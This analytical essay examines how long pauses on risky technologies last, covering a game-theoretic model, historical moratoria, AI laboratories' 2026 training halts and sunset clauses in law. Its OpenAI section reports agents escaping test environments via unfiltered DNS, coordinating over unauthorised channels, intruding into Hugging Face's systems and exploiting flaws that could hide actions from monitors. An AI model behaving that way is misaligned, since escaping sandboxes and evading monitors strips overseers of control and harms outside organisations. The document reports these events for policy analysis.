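In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips could eventually replace some visits by inspectors, but these mechanisms are at an early stage, and owners could evade them if nobody knew where the chips were. Gan's cost of monitoring also leaves out the risk that inspections might expose military and commercial secrets, which governments may mind more than the expense.

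A faster response would also make the agreement last longer, since each month the leader needs to restart shortens it by about four months. But a country can restart quickly only if it keeps its chips and research teams ready, and the same preparations would help it cheat.

Safety research is the most promising way to make a pause last longer, because it makes the pause more valuable to both sides. In Gan's model, if both countries do the same safety research and verify it, the risk of catastrophe under the pause falls by about a third. Cheating becomes less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The gain disappears if verifying the research raises monitoring costs by more than 27 per cent. Inspectors would also have to tell safety research apart from work that makes models more capable, which is often difficult.

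Safety research that also made a race less dangerous would have the opposite effect. In Gan's scenario, a single country developing AI at full speed creates a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. When Gan lowers that risk to 25 per cent, both countries have much less to gain from pausing, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the agreement fails almost immediately. If the lower risk were real, the end of the pause would be less of a loss. But a government that mistakenly believed AI had become safer would have the same reason to stop paying for inspections.

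## How long have past pauses lasted, and what ended them?

In Gan's model, two countries give up an inspected pause in about its nineteenth month. Real pauses have lasted from days to decades. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs for 34 months from November 1958, most whaling nations gave up commercial hunting about 40 years ago, and OpenAI halted the training of its best models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026. None of these pauses had a legal expiry date, so how long each lasted depended on who had to act to keep it going and who was free to end it.

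| Restraint | How long | What keeping it took | Who could end it | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | 34 months, 1958–61 | Three governments each holding back | Any of the three | Soviet tests | A 1963 treaty that allowed underground tests |
| Ban on commercial whaling | 40 years so far | Nothing, unless members vote to lift it | Three-quarters of votes cast, though any country could opt out for itself | Still in force | Norway, Iceland and Japan went back to commercial hunting |
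| Halt to some recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months, 1974–75 | Every laboratory holding back | Every laboratory | A conference that agreed on safety rules | Research under official guidelines |
| Halt to bird flu experiments | 12 months, 2012–13, planned as 60 days | About 40 researchers holding back | The researchers | New rules in several countries | A US funding pause in 2014 |
| US funding pause on gain-of-function research | 38 months, 2014–17 | Nothing, until officials wrote a new policy | The US government | A new review process | A new suspension in 2025 |
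| Six-month AI pause proposed in 2023 | Never began | Every leading laboratory stopping | Any laboratory | Nobody started it | Laboratories kept training larger models |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind | 29 months, 2023–26 | Anthropic keeping its own policy | Anthropic | A rewrite of the policy | A voluntary delay nine months later |
| OpenAI's summer halts | Two weeks for one kind of training, longer for the largest run | OpenAI holding back | OpenAI | New safeguards | Another escape in September |
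| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | OpenAI holding back | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests and repairs | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until a successor came out | OpenAI holding back | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Wider release of related models |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks from November 2026 | Anthropic holding back | Anthropic | Still running in early December | A decision due in January |

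Only the nuclear test moratorium ended the way the arithmetic of breach risk assumes, with one party resuming while the others still held back.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the only countries with nuclear weapons, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. He would renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress, especially on inspection. The deadline led to a rush of tests. The United States fired dozens of devices in the weeks before it, and the Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November.

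The nuclear test moratorium was never a signed agreement. Eisenhower extended the American suspension once, to the end of 1959, then declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. For its last 20 months, the moratorium therefore consisted of these two public statements. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Soviet officials complained that an ally of the United States was testing while they were not.

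On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The first explosion came on 1 September. More than 50 followed in about two months, including one of 50 megatons, the largest ever. A series of that size could not have been prepared in seven weeks. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviets had been preparing in secret for many months while the two sides were negotiating.

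The Americans had also pushed the limits of the moratorium. In 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory, with Eisenhower's approval, secretly ran a few dozen tiny experiments in which the nuclear material released less energy than the ordinary explosive around it. The two sides had never agreed on a definition of a nuclear test, so it was unclear whether these experiments counted.

Once the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, the United States needed two weeks to fire a small underground test and nearly eight months to begin a large series in the atmosphere. The delay was partly political, because Kennedy was reluctant to add to the fallout. He also gave a practical reason, that good scientists will not spend years preparing experiments that may never take place, and a free country could not keep its laboratories on standby waiting for somebody else to cheat. He said the United States had learned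 "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In Gan's model, too, a leader that is slow to restart its research shortens the agreement.

The three governments could still reach a new agreement after the breach because one side's success in 1961 did not stop the other from recovering. Each side could answer the other's tests with its own. In August 1963, less than two years after the 34-month pause failed, they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which inspectors would have found hardest to detect. This narrower restraint has lasted much longer than the pause, and none of the three has tested in the atmosphere in the 63 years since.

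### Whaling: hard to lift, easy to leave

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted in July 1982 to cut all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so a little more than a quarter is enough to keep the ban.

The decision required the IWC to assess, by 1990 at the latest, how the ban had affected whale stocks and to consider setting other catch limits. Its scientists took longer, but they developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the IWC accepted in 1994. The IWC has never used it to set a commercial limit, because members could not agree on inspection rules and many had come to oppose whaling however many whales there were. In 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote, 33 to 32, on a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary.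 The declaration had no legal effect because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority. Japan's 2018 proposal to reopen commercial whaling and make later changes easier lost 41 to 27.

The rules of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) made its ban on commercial whaling hard to lift but gave each country several ways out. A member that objects to a decision within 90 days is not bound by it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, in Japan's case after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland had not objected, so it left the IWC in 1992, came back ten years later with a reservation against the ban, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006. Japan spent three decades catching whales under an exemption for scientific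 research, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

Three of the seven countries that voted against the whaling ban have gone back to commercial whaling, but the ban remains in force. This is partly because the damage from one country's hunt is roughly proportional to its size. Norway's whalers take several hundred minke whales a year, which doesn't affect whale populations elsewhere. Norway's hunting also doesn't force Australia or Brazil to start again, whereas a country that expected to lose an AI race might feel it had to resume development.

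Some restraint can also remain after a country leaves an agreement. When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it could no longer use the research exemption, and it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and confined its whalers to its own waters.

The ban also had little economic effect on most of the countries that supported it. Many had no whaling industry, and demand for whale meat and oil had already fallen in most of the others. The ban is therefore a poor guide to a ban on an industry that is expected to grow.

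### What biologists did

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One kind would have put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. The other would have used DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals. Berg's group could not enforce the request, but laboratories seem to have complied.

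The halt on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Grace notes that the rules still prohibited certain experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and later loosened them as the danger came to look smaller.

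This was easy because few laboratories had the technique, most of their staff knew one another, and a large share of them depended on the same funders. The researchers also knew they could argue for their own experiments at an upcoming meeting, so waiting delayed their work by a few months but did not end their careers.

Influenza researchers also paused their work, but for longer than planned. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. After an outcry, about 40 researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. It lasted a year because governments needed much more time to decide on safety rules. When the researchers ended it, they said laboratories should restart only where governments had settled those rules, so researchers with US funding had to keep waiting.

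The next pause was compulsory for researchers who needed US government funding. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until officials had worked out a policy for reviewing such research, which took 38 months. In December 2017 the government introduced a review process and lifted the pause. It later approved new work by the two teams whose ferret experiments had started the debate over this research.

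Nobody had to renew the funding pause, so its supporters could keep it in place without doing anything. Researchers who wanted it to end had to wait for a committee to finish its work. But the pause covered only federal funding, so private companies and foreign governments could still pay for the research.

In May 2025, after the earlier pause had been lifted, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place, and gave officials 120 days to write it. NIH told researchers to suspend dozens of projects. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy, so the pause outlasted its planned four months. The 60-day pause in 2012 had overrun for the same reason.

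These two overruns are evidence against the claim that time always works against restraint. When a pause lasts until officials finish writing the rules, bureaucratic delay prolongs it. Critics then complain that beneficial research has to wait for officials who are in no hurry.

### A letter nobody followed and a pledge nobody tested

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause. The letter asked for a halt that included every key actor and that outsiders could verify, which no laboratory could achieve alone. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but no government did. Elon Musk signed the letter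 and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Anthropic made a different sort of commitment that September, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Such a promise requires no pause until that condition is met, and Anthropic never announced one under it. The company's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

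The new condition turns Carlsmith's "burning a lead" into policy, since a company without a lead has none to give up by pausing. It also makes the promise depend on what rivals do. The closer companies are to one another at the frontier, the less likely any of them is to stop, though that is also when a race is most dangerous. The old pledge lasted 29 months, and a policy change ended it before anyone had the chance to breach it.

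### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI was the first large AI company to announce that it had stopped training for safety reasons, after its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. About 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion, according to figures from the evaluation group METR in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

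The halts that followed differed in scope and length. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the document on 18 August. That run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

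OpenAI also had evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever staff ran Astra with tools. Some work on Astra could continue, but a significant amount stayed paused until engineers had moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

These pauses led to expenses that continued after they ended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring continues to use computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. Experts estimated that investigating the attack used $4 million to $15 million of compute, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Neither figure includes what the company lost by finishing its research later.

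The new monitoring rules also give teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, although somebody still has to carry out the pause.

The next escape came on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted. An agent assigned to look up information found that its test environment did not properly filter DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses. It used them to reach a public chatbot outside, although the reward system had already penalised this kind of escape. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run and said it would begin a new one with more work on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its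 developers intend.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models inside the company, while ChatGPT and the services it sells to developers kept running. Press reports disagreed on the cause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, from Norway, linked the decision to agents that had overstepped their instructions on US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the September escape.

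OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. To test the safeguards, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the repaired environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed what the agents found and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its tests had found no route to the internet that an agent could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they did not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

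The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had already been running again for about three weeks. OpenAI had also announced the pause five days after it began, so for most of the time that outsiders believed the company had stopped, it was training. OpenAI broke no agreement, because it had not promised anyone else that it would wait. A rival that had agreed to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have been pausing alone for those three weeks.

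On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

The two-week pause and the 11-day pause together cover about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October. That is a lot of time for a company in a close race to give up. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems appear. If so, repeated short halts may become the normal form of restraint inside a laboratory, more like an airline grounding its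 planes after a fault than like the pause that the 2023 letter called for.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

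Only 50 days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional users and for other companies to build into their products. Customers never got version 6.1. OpenAI began offering a version of Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that, in a document published on 18 November, OpenAI described the episode as a delay to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria.

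Holding back a release slows development less than pausing training does, because the company can keep using the model itself. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on sale and harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and halting the training of even more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not remove its risks, and the attack on Hugging Face had come from a company's own tests.

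### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first halts also followed incidents. Its review of about 141,000 evaluation runs found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations because a partner had misconfigured the tests. In its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic froze the configuration of some training environments, stopped training it considered inessential and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

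In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress would "still seem fast" and that companies had to use the extra time well.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. No incident prompted the delay; the company had decided that the models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argued that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their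 lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, a six-week delay used up between about 12 and 23 per cent of Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers.

The length of the pause is an imperfect measure of how much Anthropic gave up. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought these moves made the decision a bigger sacrifice than a simple delay. Reassigning staff is easier to reverse than publishing a model, but in the meantime fewer people were making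 Anthropic's models more capable.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest offering on record. Its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so the announcement did not cause a collapse, but investors also heard other news that day, and the rise does not show what they thought of the delay itself.

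Anthropic dropped a pledge that had sounded binding in February, then delayed its own training in November though no pledge required it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so they can end as the pledge did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade it. He wants governments to take over part of the decision by blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds until their safety has improved to match.

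OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared version of such a rule on 22 November. Developers would agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. They would also agree in advance on how to measure that level and what evidence would allow them to pass it. One measure he suggested is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample. On OpenAI's sample, which came from its own code, the error score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and he thought unknown new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. But other companies would use other data, so their scores would not be comparable, and some later training makes a model more capable without changing this score. No company had agreed to the proposal when Exame reported it. If companies did agree, each would have an interest in a measure that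 favored its own models.

### Technologies that nobody pursued

The pauses in the table are famous or recent, but they are only part of a larger record of restraint. Grace lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including gene drives, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of humans. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, for example, although they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

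The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the restraint on editing the genes of human embryos, and in 2018 he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other researchers did not rush to copy him. His success gave nobody the power to stop governments from keeping the restraint in place for everyone else.

Governments have given up weapons too. Between 31 and 38 countries, depending on how one counts, at least seriously considered building nuclear weapons, and most never built one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon that was never built.

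A list like this probably leaves out many cases, because a weapon that nobody built may leave only a memo as evidence, which is easier to miss than the arsenals left by a failed arms agreement. In a rare case from wartime physics, someone noticed what was missing. In 1940 American physicists, at the urging of Leo Szilard, began to withhold papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that the subject had vanished from American journals, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

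The record can also overstate restraint, because some technologies that seem to have been held back were simply bad or too expensive. Governments worried that nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but the aircraft were also very expensive. Some people have blamed the decline of the electric car after the 1900s on a cultural preference for petrol engines, but batteries were so poor at the time that this explanation needs more evidence than it usually gets. In other cases, one country abandoned a project while its rivals continued, which slowed that country more than it slowed the technology.

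Neglect alone can delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but by Grace's account nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. So the economic incentive to develop a new technology can be weaker than people assume. It is unlikely to be weak for AI, which earns money at every stage of its development and which several companies and governments are building at once. Abandoned technologies have more often needed a long, uncertain programme with nothing useful to sell along the way, or have belonged to a single institution that could cancel them.

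The pauses that AI companies announce are also a selected group. A company has little reason to announce that it has delayed a model, and even less to announce that it has restarted work. If OpenAI had not published its October statement, its September pause might look much longer than it was.

### How much the cases can tell

The whaling ban is the longest restraint in the table and the hardest to lift. That fits the idea that restraints last longer when they continue by default, but most of the ban's supporters had no whalers to restrain, and one case cannot show which mattered more. The gain-of-function pause also continued by default, and it lasted longer than the recombinant DNA halt, which relied on individual restraint. But that difference may have other causes, since a government imposed the gain-of-function pause, while scientists made the DNA halt themselves and had arranged a meeting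 to end it.

The cases also do not give a usable estimate of breach risk. Three countries kept the nuclear test moratorium for 34 months, a total of 8.5 country-years, with one breach. By the usual statistical standard, that is compatible with a true rate between one breach in about 340 country-years and one in about 1.5. At the lower rate, three countries would have about an 84 per cent chance of keeping a moratorium for 20 years. At the higher rate, at least one would almost certainly break it within five. Adding the AI companies' pauses does not narrow the range, because each company that could have broken its pause was also free to declare it over.

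## Do sunset clauses and renewal votes weaken restraint in national law?

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their own pauses whenever they liked, but a government that has banned something by law usually needs another law to lift the ban. Lawmakers can give up that protection by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. The ban's supporters then have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to lift it.

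Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that this default is the only formal difference between the two kinds of law, since lawmakers can repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one. The default matters because blocking a bill is nearly always easier than passing one. In the United States, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where a minority can often stop it, and then the president can veto it.

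When the First US Congress debated a tax on imports, some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that, without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Gerry's side won, and the law included an expiry date. Supporters of a ban on dangerous AI would welcome the obstacle to repeal that worried Gerry.

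### How much the default changes the odds

Suppose three bodies, such as two chambers and a president, must all agree to any change in the law. Each favours restraint with probability 0.7, independently of the others and of its own earlier votes, and they vote in years 5, 10 and 15 of a 20-year period.

Suppose a ban faces three votes, and at each vote three bodies each have an independent 70 per cent chance of favouring it. Opponents can repeal a permanent ban only if all three bodies oppose it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, at each vote. The ban therefore has a 92 per cent chance (0.973³) of surviving all three votes. Supporters can renew an expiring ban only if all three bodies favour it, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34 per cent, at each vote, so it has only a 4 per cent chance of surviving all three.

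The three bodies hold the same opinions in both cases. The difference comes from the 63 per cent of votes on which they disagree, when nothing can pass and the default applies. If they always agreed, the default would never apply, and either ban would have a 34 per cent chance of surviving.

| How the three bodies decide | Permanent ban survives | Expiring ban survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each favouring restraint 70% of the time | 92% | 4% |
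| Alike at half the votes, independently at the rest | 59% | 14% |
| Always alike | 34% | 34% |
| Independently, each favouring restraint 90% of the time | 99.7% | 39% |

An expiry date therefore weakens restraint most where power is divided, and may make little difference where one party controls every body that has to agree to renewal.

The example somewhat overstates the permanent ban's chance of survival, because opponents can try to repeal a law in any year. If they tried every year and each body formed a new opinion each time, the permanent ban would face 19 attempts and have a 59 per cent chance of surviving them all. It would still be much safer than the expiring ban.

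The same arithmetic protects bad laws. If each body favoured the ban only 30 per cent of the time, a permanent ban would still survive three votes 28 per cent of the time. Thomas Jefferson objected to permanent laws in 1789, arguing that no generation had the right to bind the next and that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". James Madison replied that nobody could say where one generation ended and the next began, and that each approaching expiry date would bring instability and faction.

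### Why lawmakers accept an expiring ban more readily

Lawmakers who doubt a ban may still vote for it if they know it will end. Suppose a legislator would gain 1 from a ban in its first five years, but has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 4 in the next five. If the ban is permanent and its supporters can block a repeal, voting for it is worth 1 + ½ × 1 − ½ × 4 = −0.5, so the legislator votes against it. If the ban expires after five years and the legislator can block its renewal if it would bring the loss, voting for it is worth 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

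In models of this kind, a law passed today becomes the default tomorrow, so a legislator may oppose a measure that looks good now for fear of being unable to get rid of it later. Gersen similarly concludes that supporters almost certainly need less effort to pass a temporary law initially than a permanent one.

Suppose that a permanent ban has a 10 per cent chance of passing and an expiring one has a 60 per cent chance. The expiring ban then produces more years of restraint on average but is less likely to last the full 20 years.

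| | Permanent ban | Expiring ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 10% | 60% |
| Average years of restraint if it passes | 19.2 | 7.5 |
| Average years of restraint, counting the chance that it never passes | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Chance of passing and lasting all 20 years | 9.2% | 2.4% |

An expiring ban gives more years of restraint on average than a permanent one if it is at least 2.6 times as likely to pass. To have a better chance than a permanent ban of providing 20 years of restraint, it would need to be about 23 times as likely to pass.

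Which of these figures matters depends on whether a ban that ends early is still useful. If safety researchers can use every extra year, 4.5 years are better than 1.9. In Gan's model, even the first year of a mutual pause greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. But if a ban is useful only when it lasts until a slow project is finished, such as an international inspection system, one that lapses halfway may achieve very little.

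A temporary law can also have effects that outlast it. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose using temporary laws as a kind of nudge. A temporary smoking ban might show bar owners that customers like clean air, and some bars might stay smoke-free after it ends. A temporary AI ban could leave behind trained inspectors and a habit of reporting large training runs. It would be less likely to leave companies content with weaker models, because they would still have a commercial reason to build stronger ones.

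Supporters of restraint could also pass an expiring ban and make it permanent at the first renewal, as Congress has done with some temporary laws. If the three bodies were as willing to make the ban permanent as to renew it, this route would have a 19 per cent chance of producing 20 years of restraint, twice the chance if supporters asked for a permanent ban at the start. But the legislator in the example would balk at a permanent ban in year 5 for the same reason as in year 1, unless the first five years had removed the fear of a loss.

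### Do lawmakers decide better the second time?

Many writers favour expiry dates because they force lawmakers to reconsider. Gersen thinks they are especially useful for newly recognised risks, which a frightened public often overestimates. Congress will probably respond to the fear anyway, and a temporary law gives the fear time to fade and researchers time to learn more. In his view, temporary laws work better when the first decision is likely to be wrong, and permanent laws when it is likely to be right.

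A first decision on AI could certainly be wrong, but the argument for sunset clauses works best when lawmakers can correct mistakes in either direction. If they wrongly renew an AI ban, people lose the benefits of better AI until the next vote, when lawmakers can end the ban. If they wrongly let it lapse, a company could publish the weights of a dangerous model before they managed to restore it, and no later vote could undo the release.

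The evidence that lawmakers use the opportunity to learn is also mixed. Kysar (2011) denies that expiry dates tend to give them better information or more flexibility. Gersen had no comprehensive study to draw on, and his examples support both sides. Congress renewed some laws without changing anything but the expiry date, and it extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and it changed the Superfund law on toxic waste extensively when renewing it in 1986.

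After the first American state passed a general sunset law in 1976, about half the states adopted some version, requiring legislators to review government agencies or let them close. The idea soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and had uncertain benefits. Adler and Walker (2020) nevertheless argue that Congress should return to reauthorising laws regularly.

An expiry date at least gets a subject onto the agenda. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs, according to figures that Gersen cites. This is a doubtful benefit for supporters of a ban, because the ban lapses unless they win again.

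### Lobbying and preparing for the expiry date

Opponents of a three-year ban have little reason to campaign against it in its second year, because they can block its renewal more cheaply a year later. Supporters have to turn out at every renewal, perhaps long after the event that first frightened the public. Gersen expects both sides to treat a ten-year ban as permanent at first. Longer terms therefore delay the lobbying and reduce the number of votes at which the ban could lapse.

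Repeated votes may make lobbyists more honest. A company that misleads a committee about the cost of a ban must return to that committee, or its successor, at the next renewal, when lawmakers can punish it. This incentive disappears if the company expects the ban to lapse for good, since it will not need the committee's trust again.

An expected expiry also changes how companies behave while a law is in force. Gersen notes that if a law requires costly changes and people expect it to lapse, they may barely change at all, which gives lawmakers a false picture of what a permanent law would do. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who were confident an AI agreement would expire could prepare in advance. Such a company would keep its researchers together, continue buying chips and plan its first large training run for the day after the ban ended.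 Development could therefore speed up more after a ban expired on schedule than after an unexpected repeal.

### What would replace the ban

At a renewal vote, legislators choose between the ban and the permanent law that would apply without it. Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* concludes that renewal depends on that permanent law and on whether the people whose agreement is needed can accept it. In the United States these include the president, the median member of the House majority and the sixtieth senator, whose vote can end a filibuster.

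For example, suppose AI laws are scored from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban), and three legislators, who must all agree to any change, prefer 3, 5 and 8. The temporary law is at 5. If its expiry would bring back 0, the legislator who prefers 3 would accept renewal, because 5 is closer to 3 than 0 is. If its expiry would bring back a mild rule at 3, that legislator would refuse renewal to get the rule they prefer, and the law would lapse.

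The mild rule therefore makes the stricter temporary law harder to renew. By the same logic, supporters of a ban could protect it by having an even stricter rule take effect when it expires. If the fallback were 9, all three legislators would want to replace it, but the one at 8 would accept only a law between 7 and 9, so the result would be stricter than the original law. Lawmakers who wanted the expiry date as a way out of the ban would notice this and might refuse to vote for it.

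Also, renewal talks can fail even when everyone dislikes what happens if the law lapses. Martin (2025) models laws that fit the world less and less well as it changes and so need repair. The majority can use this need to get more of what it wants, and the minority may obstruct for electoral advantage, so the two sides do not always repair the law. Martin models gradual decay, but an expiring law creates the same need for action on a single day.

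### Two bans that lapsed

Congress renewed the US ban on offshore drilling 26 times. Starting in 1982, it barred the Department of the Interior from spending money on oil and gas leasing in large parts of the outer continental shelf, the federally controlled seabed beyond state waters. The ban was a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, so it lasted only one budget year at a time. Hagerty (2011), in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, reports that Congress passed such provisions every year for 27 years.

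In the worked example, three independent bodies would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of renewing a measure 26 times in a row. Renewal is more likely in practice because lawmakers do not form new opinions every year, and because a rider is attached to a bill that Congress badly wants to pass. Opponents of the drilling ban had to get it removed from the spending bill or vote against the government's budget.

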